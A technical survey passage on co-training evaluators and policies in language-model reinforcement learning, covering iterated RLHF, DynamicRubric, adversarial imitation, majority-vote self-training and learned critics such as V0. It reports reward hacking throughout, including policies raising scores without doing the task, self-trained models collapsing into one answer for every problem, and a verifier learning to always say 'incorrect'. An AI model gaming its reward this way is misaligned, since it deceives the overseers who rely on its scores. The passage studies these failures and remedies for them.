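Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied after so much optimization. This plausibly hurts both reward model training and reinforcement learning. Comparing two nearly identical responses provides little training signal for the reward model. Reinforcement learning can make a better response more common only if the policy sometimes writes one, so even an accurate evaluator doesn't help much when the policy no longer does.

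Blending the latest policy with its previous starting point improved results steadily on average, and it worked better with the larger reward model, but it couldn't repair the runs that had overoptimized most. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable method, although it discards the previous round's policy training and limits how much the policy can improve. All these results come from very small models, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending may become more competitive as reward models grow.

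### When the reward model is too small

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can reinforce errors even when the labels are right. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so the policy influences its own future scores. Ordinary algorithms ignore this influence and treat the current reward model as fixed.

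In their simplest case, the reward model learns from true quality scores with a squared-error loss. One training step on a response then changes that response's score by approximately

−η(r − U)‖∇r‖²,

where η is the learning rate, r the current score, U the true quality, and ∇r the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. An overrated response will therefore lose points once the reward model trains on it. Gauthier and colleagues add a term of this form to the policy's reward, so that the policy avoids responses whose scores are about to fall and favors underrated ones.

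The first test used a problem where the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space and quality peaks at one location. The reward model was a small network trained on the 50 most recent samples, all with correct scores. The ordinary policy approached the peak at first but then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Giving the reward model more capacity could also substantially improve the ordinary policy. This fits the straight-line example, where the trouble came from a reward model that couldn't represent true quality and could reduce one error only by increasing another.

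The language-model test gives weaker support. It trained a 1-billion-parameter policy for 500 steps and updated only the last layer of the reward model. The corrected policy won 63 percent of its comparisons with ordinary iterated RLHF, excluding ties. But this version of the correction used the true preferences to choose which responses to train on, and the ordinary method didn't have that information. A version that estimated the correction from two successive reward models won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374.

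While developing *Llama 2*, Meta's team checked for a similar divergence by also scoring responses with a more general reward model trained on public data. They found none and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. Their own reward models started from the chat model's checkpoints, so they had far more capacity than a single trainable layer.

### How often to retrain

In the straight-line example, the policy reached the best length only when it moved a short distance between updates. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared how often to update the reward model for a policy with 9 billion parameters. A separate reward model, based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human choices. One version trained the policy's reward model once, on responses from the starting policy. Another retrained it from scratch after every 400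 batches of 64 comparisons, and a third adjusted it after every batch.

Asghari and colleagues' best method updated after every batch and matched the train-once version with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. Frequent updating doesn't explain all of this gain, because the method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and chose informative pairs of responses to label. Frequent updating was also unstable by itself. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

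Retraining the reward model from scratch on all the comparisons so far takes more compute as the rounds become shorter. Eight rounds of 400 batches cover about 200,000 comparisons. The reward model trains on one round's data the first time, two rounds' data the second time, and so on, for a total of 36 rounds' worth. That is 4.5 times as much training as training once on all eight. With 16 shorter rounds, the factor is 8.5. Adjusting the existing reward model instead avoids most of this extra compute. Labeling doesn't have to cost more, since the same number of comparisons can come from several policies instead of one, but people have to be available to label them during training.

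### DynamicRubric: criteria written after the responses

Retraining usually aims to make an evaluator more accurate on new responses. But an evaluator can also stop being useful because the policy's responses have become too similar for its scores to distinguish. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, addresses this problem with a generator that writes new grading criteria for each set of responses.

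1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. The generator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reads the prompt and all eight responses. It writes a list of yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.
3. A frozen language model, the verifier, answers every criterion for every response.
4. Each response's score is the weighted share of its criteria that got a yes.

One example in the paper is a question about the angular momentum of a hurricane. Before training, the generator's criteria were whether a response used the right formula, reasoned step by step and gave its answer in the requested format. Both candidate responses did, so they tied at 15 points. After training, the criteria included details such as whether the response calculated the rotation rate from wind speed and radius. The better response scored 53 points and the other 24.

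A short calculation explains why ties matter. Let αᵢ be response i's share of the policy's probability within the set, and let Eᵢ be its score. The average score is Σᵢ αᵢEᵢ. Moving a small share ε from response j to response i changes this average by

ε(Eᵢ − Eⱼ).

Moving probability from a lower-scored response to a higher-scored one therefore raises the policy's expected score by the gap between the two scores, per unit of probability moved. Moving probability between tied responses doesn't change the expected score. This holds even if the scores are wrong, so it doesn't show that larger gaps are better. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels any uniform stretching of the gaps, so the new criteria help mainly by breaking ties and ordering the responses correctly.

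### Why separation needs a reference ranking

Developers rarely have rankings of the current policy's responses, so the generator's first reward doesn't use any. If v̄ₘ is the share of responses that satisfy criterion m and wₘ is the criterion's weight, the separation reward is

Σₘ wₘ v̄ₘ(1 − v̄ₘ) / Σₘ wₘ.

A criterion that all eight responses satisfy contributes nothing. Before weighting, one that two satisfy contributes 0.19, and one that four satisfy contributes 0.25, the maximum.

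This reward doesn't distinguish good criteria from bad ones. Swapping every yes and no turns v̄ₘ into 1 − v̄ₘ and leaves the product unchanged, but it reverses every gap between scores. A generator whose criteria rewarded ignoring the user's instructions would get the same separation reward as one whose criteria rewarded following them. Irrelevant criteria would also get the same reward if they split the responses in the same proportions.

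A second reward therefore uses prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The generator sees only the policy's responses to such a prompt and writes criteria for them. The verifier then applies those criteria to the seven ranked responses. If Sᵢ is the score of the response at rank i, the reward is

Σ log σ(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / ((j − i) · 2^(i−1)), summed over all pairs in which i ranks above j.

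It is highest when the scores follow the ranking, and it gives the most weight to top responses and close neighbors. The generator never receives the ranked responses, so it can't write criteria that apply only to them.

The generator's average accuracy on six preference benchmarks was 58.1 percent with both rewards, 56.9 percent with the separation reward alone, and 52.7 percent with the rankings alone. The small loss without rankings is surprising because the separation reward could easily point the wrong way. The generator probably had a fair ability to recognize good answers before this training began. The benchmarks also count ties as errors, which favors any reward that discourages ties. The untrained generator averaged 38 percent, and on one test with two options it scored 36 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

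Fixed rankings can become outdated too. Suppose the policy becomes much better than all seven ranked responses, and the generator writes demanding criteria that only some of the policy's responses meet. If all seven ranked responses fail every criterion, they tie and would still tie if every answer were flipped, so the rankings can't be used to determine which direction is right. In production, the developers refresh the ranked responses.

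### Is it freshness or extra training?

The table compares policies with 8 billion parameters trained on scores from different sources. Another language model assigned the grades in the first two columns. GPU hours include only policy training and are given relative to a run without a learned evaluator.

| Source of scores | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5 | 16.4 | – |
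| Reward model, 27B | 50.6 | 22.3 | 2.2× |
| Reward model, 70B | 35.2 | 17.5 | 2.4× |
| Criteria from a 235B model that saw only the prompt | 58.5 | 25.2 | 2.5× |
| DynamicRubric, 8B | 67.1 | 30.7 | 3.0× |

The figure of 2.5 doesn't include writing the criteria. DynamicRubric also came first when GPT-4.1 did the grading. Tencent has deployed a model trained this way in WeChat's search service. In an online test there, the model increased searches and time spent, but the company hasn't published the size of the effect.

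These comparisons show that the whole method works, but the competing evaluators differ in much more than how recently they were updated. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* examines updating more directly in a crossed experiment. Generator G₁ had trained on responses from the original policy, P₀, and policy P₁ had then trained on scores from G₁. The researchers continued training G₁ and P₁, each with either an older or a newer partner.

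| What continued training | Older partner | Newer partner | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator G₁ | Responses from P₀ | Responses from P₁ | Newer |
| Policy P₁ | Scores from G₁ | Scores from G₂ | Newer |

Training the generator G₁ on responses from P₁ produced G₂. The first comparison is well controlled because both generators started from G₁ and only the source of the responses differed. Training on the new responses improved accuracy on preference benchmarks more than continuing with the old ones, which sometimes reduced accuracy.

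The second comparison doesn't isolate freshness. G₂ had seen more recent responses than G₁, but it had also had another round of training, and either could explain why P₁ improved more with it. The missing test is to train P₁ on scores from the generator that got its extra round on old responses. If that policy did as well as the one trained with G₂, the extra round would explain the larger improvement. The first comparison makes that explanation less likely, because extra training on old responses didn't reliably make the generator more accurate. But it measured accuracy on fixed benchmarks, and in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, such benchmarks poorly predicted how much a policy learned from a reward model.

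### What an updated evaluator can lose

An evaluator that trains only on the newest responses may get worse at judging older ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges that had to pick which of two answers from the same model was correct. The study's older models solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50 percent.

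Judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, with all three base models and all three training methods the researchers used. Judges trained on the newer answers did worse on the older ones, so the two results can't both be explained by better models' mistakes being harder to spot.

The loss from updating was still small. Judges trained on the newer answers did nearly as well on the older answers as judges trained on those older answers, and sometimes better. Training on the older answers first and then the newer ones gave the most even accuracy across both. Singh and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on, which new answers to the same questions wouldn't fix.

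Old responses can matter for the policy as well. Up to the third version of the *Llama 2* chat model, Meta trained each new version only on the best responses from the version before. The third version was better overall but worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The team reported that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but published no figures.

Retraining also makes scores from different rounds incomparable. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, an ambiguity that *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also notes. One reward model may therefore give a response a 3 and the next give it a 5, even if both predict the same choices, so a rising average score across rounds doesn't prove that the policy has improved. The same ambiguity makes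 it risky to take the minimum over several reward models, since a model whose scores are all 2 points lower will nearly always supply the minimum.

Such an offset cancels within GRPO. To compare rounds, developers can set the average score of a reference policy's responses to each prompt to a constant, or score old and new responses with the same reward model. Meta's team compared versions more directly, without a reward model. They sampled from both the old and the new version in the next round of labeling, so people compared the two on new prompts while producing the comparisons the team needed anyway.

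## What can go wrong when evaluator and policy learn together?

In iterated RLHF, every retraining gives the evaluator new information from outside the loop. Other methods take the evaluator's labels from the policy's own behavior, or use one network for both jobs. With these methods, the evaluator and policy can come to agree without either improving. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, name this co-adaptation as one of three causes of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task. They argue that the evaluator and policy often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

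### A score that vanishes when training succeeds

In one kind of joint training, we can calculate exactly how the evaluator depends on the policy. Imitation learning trains a policy to behave like an expert from recorded examples, without any reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which adds a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's. The policy gets a higher score for actions that look like the expert's, and the two networks take turns updating.

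Suppose there is only one situation, in which the expert takes an action with frequency e and the policy takes it with frequency p. If D is the discriminator's estimate that the action came from the expert, training maximizes e log D + p log(1 − D) for each action. The maximum is at

D = e / (e + p).

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives the formula in this form, while Ho and Ermon's D is the probability that the action came from the policy. The table shows the best scores when the expert chooses action a 80 percent of the time and action b 20 percent.

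| How often the policy chooses a | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The scores push the policy toward the expert's behavior whether it chooses a too often or too rarely. Once the policy matches the expert, both actions score 0.5. A developer who freezes the discriminator at that point can't use it to train a new policy, because every action earns the same reward. Freezing the first discriminator doesn't work either. It always scores a above b, so a policy that maximizes its score chooses a every time, which the expert doesn't do.

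None of this matters while the two networks train together. On the harder simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's policies nearly always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, and they matched it on a humanoid walking task. The expert's recordings don't change, so they keep directing the training toward the right behavior. But equal scores indicate success only if the discriminator is good, because one too weak to detect any difference also returns 0.5 for everything.

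### Recovering a reward that lasts

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get a reusable reward out of the same contest. Their method, AIRL, puts the policy's own probability into the discriminator's formula:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

The network learns only f. In the example, exp(f) = 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b gives the right scores in every row of the table, so f can stay the same while the policy changes. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The second term favors actions the policy rarely chooses. A new policy trained on this reward with f frozen settles at choosing a 80 percent of the time and b 20 percent, where both actions get the same reward.

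But f is still an advantage, in this case the expert's, and it depends on the environment where the expert acted. If a wall in a maze moves, f keeps rewarding the old route. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to capture the reward and h the value of each state. Adding the h terms to a reward never changes which policy is best, so they can absorb whatever belongs to the old route.

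Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the expert is optimal, the true reward depends only on the state, and each action always has the same result. The proof also assumes that chains of links join all the environment's states, where two states are linked if both can directly follow some third state.

In one test, the researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, carried over without retraining, scored −59. But making the reward depend only on states can hurt performance when nothing changes after training. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, it lowered the imitation score from 1,840 to 892, possibly because the true reward also depends on the actions.

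### Stable but not the best

Most evaluators don't have a fixed expert to imitate, so we need another way to tell where joint training will end. Wolf and colleagues applied the idea of performative stability to iterated RLHF. The idea comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). *Performative Prediction* contrasts a stable model with an optimal one, which has the lowest possible error on the data it produces.

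Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Retraining treats the latest data as given and sets the next θ to μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, and approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. At that limit, the forecast for X = +1 is about 77 percent and equals the actual probability.

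The average squared error at this stable point is 0.179. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4 and an error of 0.170. It forecasts 90 percent when the actual probability is 80 percent, but more extreme forecasts make the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds. Retraining can't find this optimum because each round treats the data as fixed, even though a different forecast would change it.

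Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining converges. Let ε be the most that the data can shift, in Wasserstein distance, when the model's parameters move by one unit. Let β limit how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, and let γ (not the discount factor here) be the least curvature of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges to a single stable point if

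ε < γ/β.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. When it does settle, the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data. Weak feedback (small ε) therefore keeps them close together, but the bound can be too large to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases that satisfy the convergence condition but whose only stable point has the highest error of any model.

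The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss has no such minimum curvature. "Optimal" also refers only to prediction error, which can shrink because the policy's outputs have become easier to score. Suppose a policy writes only response A, which has a true quality of 0.5, and the evaluator scores it correctly. The evaluator gives response B a 0.3, but B's true quality is 0.9. Retraining the evaluator on the policy's outputs changes neither score, and training the policy on these scores doesn't change what it writes. The pair is stable and the evaluator makes no errors on the policy's outputs, but the policy never switches to the better response.

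### Learning from a majority vote

The most direct way to get labels from a policy is to sample several answers and treat the most common one as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampling 32 answers to each mathematics problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the most common one and 0 to the rest, then updates the policy. The updated policy generates the answers that determine the next round of labels.

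Suppose a policy is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. On 60 of 100 problems, that answer is right, and the policy gives it 60 percent of the time. On the other 40, the policy gives the same wrong answer 50 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent. Its accuracy is 44 percent, and its average reward is 0.56. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a vote drives the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether or not it is right. Here that raises accuracy to 60 percent and the reward to 1. What the policy learns on one problem may also change the vote on another, so real gains can be larger. But a policy that answers "7" to every problem would also get a reward of 1, with an accuracy near zero, so the reward can't be used to tell the two outcomes apart.

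Shafayat and colleagues observed both. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the true answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, SRT matched that training at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training for more than two passes on an easier set also led to collapse.

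Training stayed stable, and worked about as well as SRT, when the labels came from votes collected once from the starting model and never updated. Some of these labels are wrong, but the policy can't change them, so it earns little reward by giving the same answer to every question. Fresh labels helped in iterated RLHF because they added new judgments from an outside evaluator. In SRT, fresh labels only reflect the answers the policy already tends to give, so updating them lets the policy change what it is rewarded for.

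Two other remedies helped. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems considerably delayed the collapse, and accuracy rose to about the level reached by training on the whole set with true answers. They could select these problems without knowing any true answers, by how strongly the policy's answers to each problem agreed.

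SRT didn't collapse when it was applied directly to a test of 30 problems, even though the model ended up giving the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem. The paper suggests that with so few problems, the model's answers to each one soon agree, after which all the rewards are equal and training stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers still differ, and the model can make them agree by ignoring the problem and always giving the same answer.

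Newer methods make the vote harder to exploit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two. One also requires agreement across related questions and uses a slowly updated copy of the model as teacher. The other intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the vote. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

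### One network for writing and checking

Sharing weights creates another kind of dependence, even when the reward is sound. *SPARK* (2025) trains one model as both policy and judge. It first uses the policy's answers for reinforcement learning, then reuses them, along with their correctness, to teach the same model to evaluate and improve solutions. Such a judge could also favor its own answers, as some separate LLM judges do.

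Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested a version of this on programming. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 311 short Python problems. The reward was the share of unit tests passed, minus penalties for crashes and similar failures. In a second run, they also trained the model to repair its failing programs and to pick the better of two programs. Both runs updated the same adapter, a set of added weights that makes up about 1 percent of the model. The table compares the two runs after five iterations.

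| | Before training | Unit tests only | With repair and judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 new problems) | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Held-out problems of the training kind | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Training problems | – | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | – | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Tokens per answer in training | – | about 180 | 95 |

The second run had moved about 34 times as far from the starting model, despite a stronger KL penalty. Its answers had also shrunk from 185 tokens to 95. Batjargal and Tomuro attribute this to the mixture of targets, since a comparison needs only a single token while a programming problem needs a whole program. They suggest using a separate adapter for each task.

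The drift is much clearer than the loss of accuracy. The HumanEval gap is about four problems, and each condition had only one run. The run with unit tests alone scored 81.6 percent at the fourth iteration and 79.6 percent at the fifth, so one iteration can change the score by nearly as much as the gap between the runs. The second run also made more updates, and Batjargal and Tomuro didn't test whether the same number of ordinary updates would have caused similar drift.

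The study provides little evidence about judging. Repair had a weight of 1, picking the better program had a weight of 0.05, and judging single programs had a weight of 0. Repair training didn't improve repair, since the model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 after the sixth iteration. The model's verdicts never served as rewards, so the policy had no opportunity to exploit them. The experiment shows that extra training tasks can interfere with a shared network's main task, which is a different problem from an evaluator and a policy reinforcing each other's mistakes.

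### Two networks and an answer key

*RL Tango* (2025) reports larger gains with separate networks. A 7-billion-parameter generator writes solutions to math problems, and a verifier of about the same size judges every step and then the whole solution. Training alternates between three generator updates and one verifier update.

Both networks learn from known final answers, without labels for the individual steps. The generator's reward depends mainly on whether its final answer is correct. The verifier's judgments of the steps add a smaller part. In the GRPO version, the weight of that part falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during training to limit reward hacking. The verifier is rewarded when its overall verdict matches the answer key, and also receives some reward for following the required format.

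Training can still fail even with an answer key. Early on, most of the generator's solutions are wrong, so a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is usually right. In the experiments, the verifier quickly learned to give only this answer, which made its feedback on the steps useless to the generator. The remedy was to weight each solution by one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class, right or wrong. With 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, each right solution counts three times as much as each wrong one.

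After 200 generator updates, the joint method averaged 46.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 percent for GRPO with the answer key alone. On four other kinds of reasoning tasks, it averaged 61.1 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy on one of the mathematics benchmarks in 60 updates, not counting the work of training and running the verifier. One headline result, a doubling of accuracy on the 2025 AIME, means that the model solved six of 30 problems instead of three.

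A smaller experiment compared joint training with freezing either side. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and a program could check every step. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished below ordinary GRPO. With a frozen generator, the verifier improved at first but soon leveled off. Joint training was best for both. However, the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so its failure doesn't show that a good verifier has to keep learning. To test that, the researchers could have trained a verifier on the starting generator's solutions and then frozen it.

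*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model after every batch and gives it the reference answer along with the response. In one test, 96 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker accepted were right, but it recognized only 63 percent of the right answers because it often failed to extract an answer in an unfamiliar format. *Cooper* therefore uses a policy response that the checker accepted as the good example, and creates the bad example by having another language model rewrite that response to reach a wrong answer.

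Because the two examples start from the same response, they should share much of the policy's current style, so rewarding style would do little to help the reward model tell them apart. But the bad examples don't come from the policy. If the policy learns a trick that gets high scores for wrong answers, the reward model's training data may never include that trick labeled as bad. Hong and colleagues report that updating the reward model reduced reward hacking, but average accuracy rose by only 0.54 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

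| Method | What learns | Outside signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL (Ho and Ermon) | Policy and discriminator | Expert's recordings | Close to the expert on most tasks |
| SRT (Shafayat and colleagues) | Policy, which also supplies the vote | None | Early gains, then collapse on hard problems |
| SRT with frozen votes | Policy only | None, but labels don't change | Similar gains, stable |
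| Code study (Batjargal and Tomuro) | One shared adapter | Unit tests | Large drift, no lasting gain on new problems |
| *RL Tango* | Generator and verifier | Answer key for both | Large gains |
| *Cooper* | Policy and reward model | Reference answers and a rule-based checker | Small gain |

An outside signal seems to matter more than whether the evaluator keeps learning. Only one method collapsed completely, and it was the only one whose labels both came from the policy and changed with it. Freezing those labels was enough to prevent the collapse. The network in the code study drifted despite a reliable outside signal, so a good reward doesn't stop a network's other training tasks from causing drift. However, these studies differ in model, task and length, and none varied only the amount of outside signal.

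The successful verifiers and reward models also had known answers to draw on. With a known answer, a checker can already grade the finished solution, and the learned evaluator only adds detail or tolerance for unusual formats. Learned evaluators are needed most for open-ended requests, which have no answer key, so the outside signal has to come from something like DynamicRubric's reference rankings.

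## Can an evaluator be told which policy it is judging?

A critic that reads only the half-finished proof, s, gives it the same score whether the solver is strong or weak. If the critic also takes a description of the solver, z, it can learn a function V(s, z) that returns 0.9 for the strong solver and 0.3 for the weak one. When the policy changes, developers only have to update the description. This could correct scores that are too high or too low, whereas Qiao and colleagues' adjustment can only lower them.

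The description has to separate policies whose values differ. If the two solvers share a description and appear equally often in the training data, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.3 for each. In general, no critic can get its average squared error below

E[Var(V^π(s) | s, z)],

the average variance of the true values among policies with the same description.

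Zhang and colleagues give a real example of the problem. Two language models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, worked on the same question about complex numbers. Their solutions began almost identically, and both correctly found that the answer lay on a line or a circle, so a critic that read only this part couldn't have told the two models apart. The larger model then used a geometric argument and solved the problem, while the smaller one switched to trigonometry and failed.

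### Giving the critic the policy's weights

The most complete description of a policy is the policy itself. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, point out that critics normally learn from the behavior of many past policies without knowing which policy produced what, so old policies can influence their estimates in unpredictable ways. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, add the policy's weights θ to the critic's input. In the simplest version, the critic takes only θ and predicts the policy's return from the start of a task. Training repeats three steps:

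1. Add noise to the policy's weights, run it through the task once, and store the new weights with the return.
2. Train the critic V(θ) to predict the stored returns.
3. Change the policy's weights in the direction that raises V(θ).

An old return never becomes a wrong label, because it stays attached to the weights that earned it.

To test whether the critic could judge new policies, the researchers froze it partway through training on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. They then created policies with random weights and trained them only by following the critic's gradient, without running them in the simulator. These policies reached an average return of 297, while the best policy the critic had learned from scored 225.

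In another Swimmer test, the critic learned from a fixed dataset in which no policy scored above 58. New policies trained on this critic reached 237 but later fell back to 167. The likely cause is one Harb and colleagues warn about: following the gradient can lead to policies unlike any the critic has learned from. A critic that takes the policy as input still has to extrapolate when the policy is new.

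The method failed on Reacher, a robot-arm task that an ordinary actor–critic algorithm learned quickly. Training larger policies from scratch with a frozen critic worked only in the simplest environments. Size is an even greater obstacle for language models. If a critic's first layer had 1,000 units and each took all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter policy as input, that layer alone would need 8 trillion weights.

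### Fingerprints

Harb and colleagues replace the weights with a fingerprint of the policy's behavior. The critic stores a small set of artificial situations, called probing states, and takes as input what the policy would do in each one. Training adjusts the probing states along with the critic's other parameters, so that good and bad policies come to act differently in them. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, compare this to a teacher who learns both which exam questions to ask and how to grade the answers.

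Their critic used 200 probing states for simulated robots. Because a fingerprint records only behavior, the same critic could also train policies with architectures it had not learned from. In a test on handwritten digits, they trained a critic on image classifiers that were at most 12 percent accurate, then trained a new classifier using only the frozen critic's gradient. The new classifier reached about 65 percent accuracy.

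A much simpler label is the policy's number of training steps. *Value function estimation using conditional diffusion models for control* (2023) uses this as one of its two policy descriptions. It orders the checkpoints of a single run, but the same number may describe a very different policy in another run. During training, the current policy's number is also always higher than any the critic has learned from.

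### V0: a record of successes and failures

For a language model, questions with known answers can serve as the probing states. V0, a model by Zhang and colleagues, takes a new question and a record of 256 questions that a policy has attempted, each marked right or wrong. It estimates the probability that the policy will solve the new question.

A frozen language model first turns each question into a list of numbers, and a small trained network extracts the features that help predict success. TabPFN, a network already trained to fill in missing entries in small tables, then treats the 256 past questions as complete rows and the new question as a row with its result missing. To evaluate another policy, developers supply another record without changing V0's weights.

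The training data came from three language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained each one on mathematics with GRPO and saved about 247 checkpoints. They estimated each checkpoint's true success rate on a question from ten attempts.

### Judging the policy and ignoring the question

A model trained on such data can achieve a fairly low loss without using the new question. Suppose half of the examples come from a policy that solves 80 percent of its questions, and half from one that solves 20 percent. Always predicting 0.5 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Predicting each policy's overall success rate lowers the loss to 0.50. But this predictor would be little use as a critic, because it gives the same score to a policy's easy and hard questions.

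Zhang and colleagues describe this shortcut by splitting the available information in two. If Y is the result, X the question and C the policy's record, then

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C).

The first term on the right is the information the record alone gives about the result. The second is the information the question adds once the record is known. The first is easier to learn, so ordinary training tends to favor it.

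Their remedy adds a ranking loss that compares two questions for the same policy. If the policy solved x₁ and failed x₂, and s is V0's score before its conversion to a probability, the loss is

−log σ(s(x₁, C) − s(x₂, C)).

If the model raises both scores in a pair because the policy is strong, the difference between them doesn't change. A model that relies only on the policy's overall strength has a difference of 0 on every pair, so its ranking loss stays at 0.69. To lower the loss, it has to learn which questions this policy is likely to solve.

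Ranking loss alone can't determine the level of the scores, as in Bradley–Terry training of a reward model, so V0 trains on one quarter ranking loss and three quarters cross-entropy. On questions V0 hadn't trained on, the researchers measured its AUC, which is how often it scored a question the policy usually solved above one it usually failed. A model that uses only the shortcut has an AUC of 0.5. V0's was 0.686 with cross-entropy alone, 0.578 with ranking alone and 0.705 with both. Adding the ranking loss helped, but V0 already used the question to a large extent when trained with cross-entropy alone, so the shortcut was less of a problem than the theory might suggest.

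### Comparison with critics that keep training

Zhang and colleagues compared V0 with an ordinary critic that continued training as the policy changed and with a critic retrained from scratch at every step. In the table, "checkpoint accuracy" is how often the evaluator correctly picked which of two checkpoints did better on the same question. The last column is the mean squared error of the predicted success rates.

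| Policy | Evaluator | AUC | Checkpoint accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Ordinary critic | 0.840 | 0.675 | 0.113 |
| | Retrained critic | 0.757 | 0.876 | 0.187 |
| | V0 | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3 4B | Ordinary critic | 0.898 | 0.600 | 0.098 |
| | Retrained critic | 0.710 | 0.792 | 0.213 |
| | V0 | 0.904 | 0.884 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary critic | 0.830 | 0.547 | 0.140 |
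| | Retrained critic | 0.701 | 0.854 | 0.144 |
| | V0 | 0.879 | 0.956 | 0.099 |

For Qwen3 4B, V0 tied with the ordinary critic on error and was only slightly ahead on AUC. Its clearest advantage was in checkpoint accuracy, which depends most directly on detecting that the policy has changed.

In these tests, the evaluators could train on the same questions at earlier steps. When Zhang and colleagues held the test questions out of training, V0's AUC fell to 0.69–0.71 and the ordinary critic's to 0.51–0.56, which is close to guessing. Much of the ordinary critic's apparent skill, and some of V0's, therefore came from memorizing questions. V0's AUC also stayed fairly stable on later checkpoints, other model architectures and harder subjects than those in its training data.

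V0 can also help decide how many attempts GRPO should make at each question. If the policy succeeds with probability p, Zhang and colleagues value B attempts at

B(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)^(B−1)],

which is the expected number of wrong answers in groups that also contain a right one. Suppose a policy's success rate on a question has risen from 30 to 90 percent since its last attempts. The old rate values eight new attempts at 5.1, but the current rate values them at only 0.8.

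Using V0's predictions instead of success rates from the previous pass through the data improved the trained policy on four of five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 44.6 to 50.2 percent on the 2024 AIME but fell slightly on MATH500, from 90.9 to 90.4 percent.

### When the record is out of date

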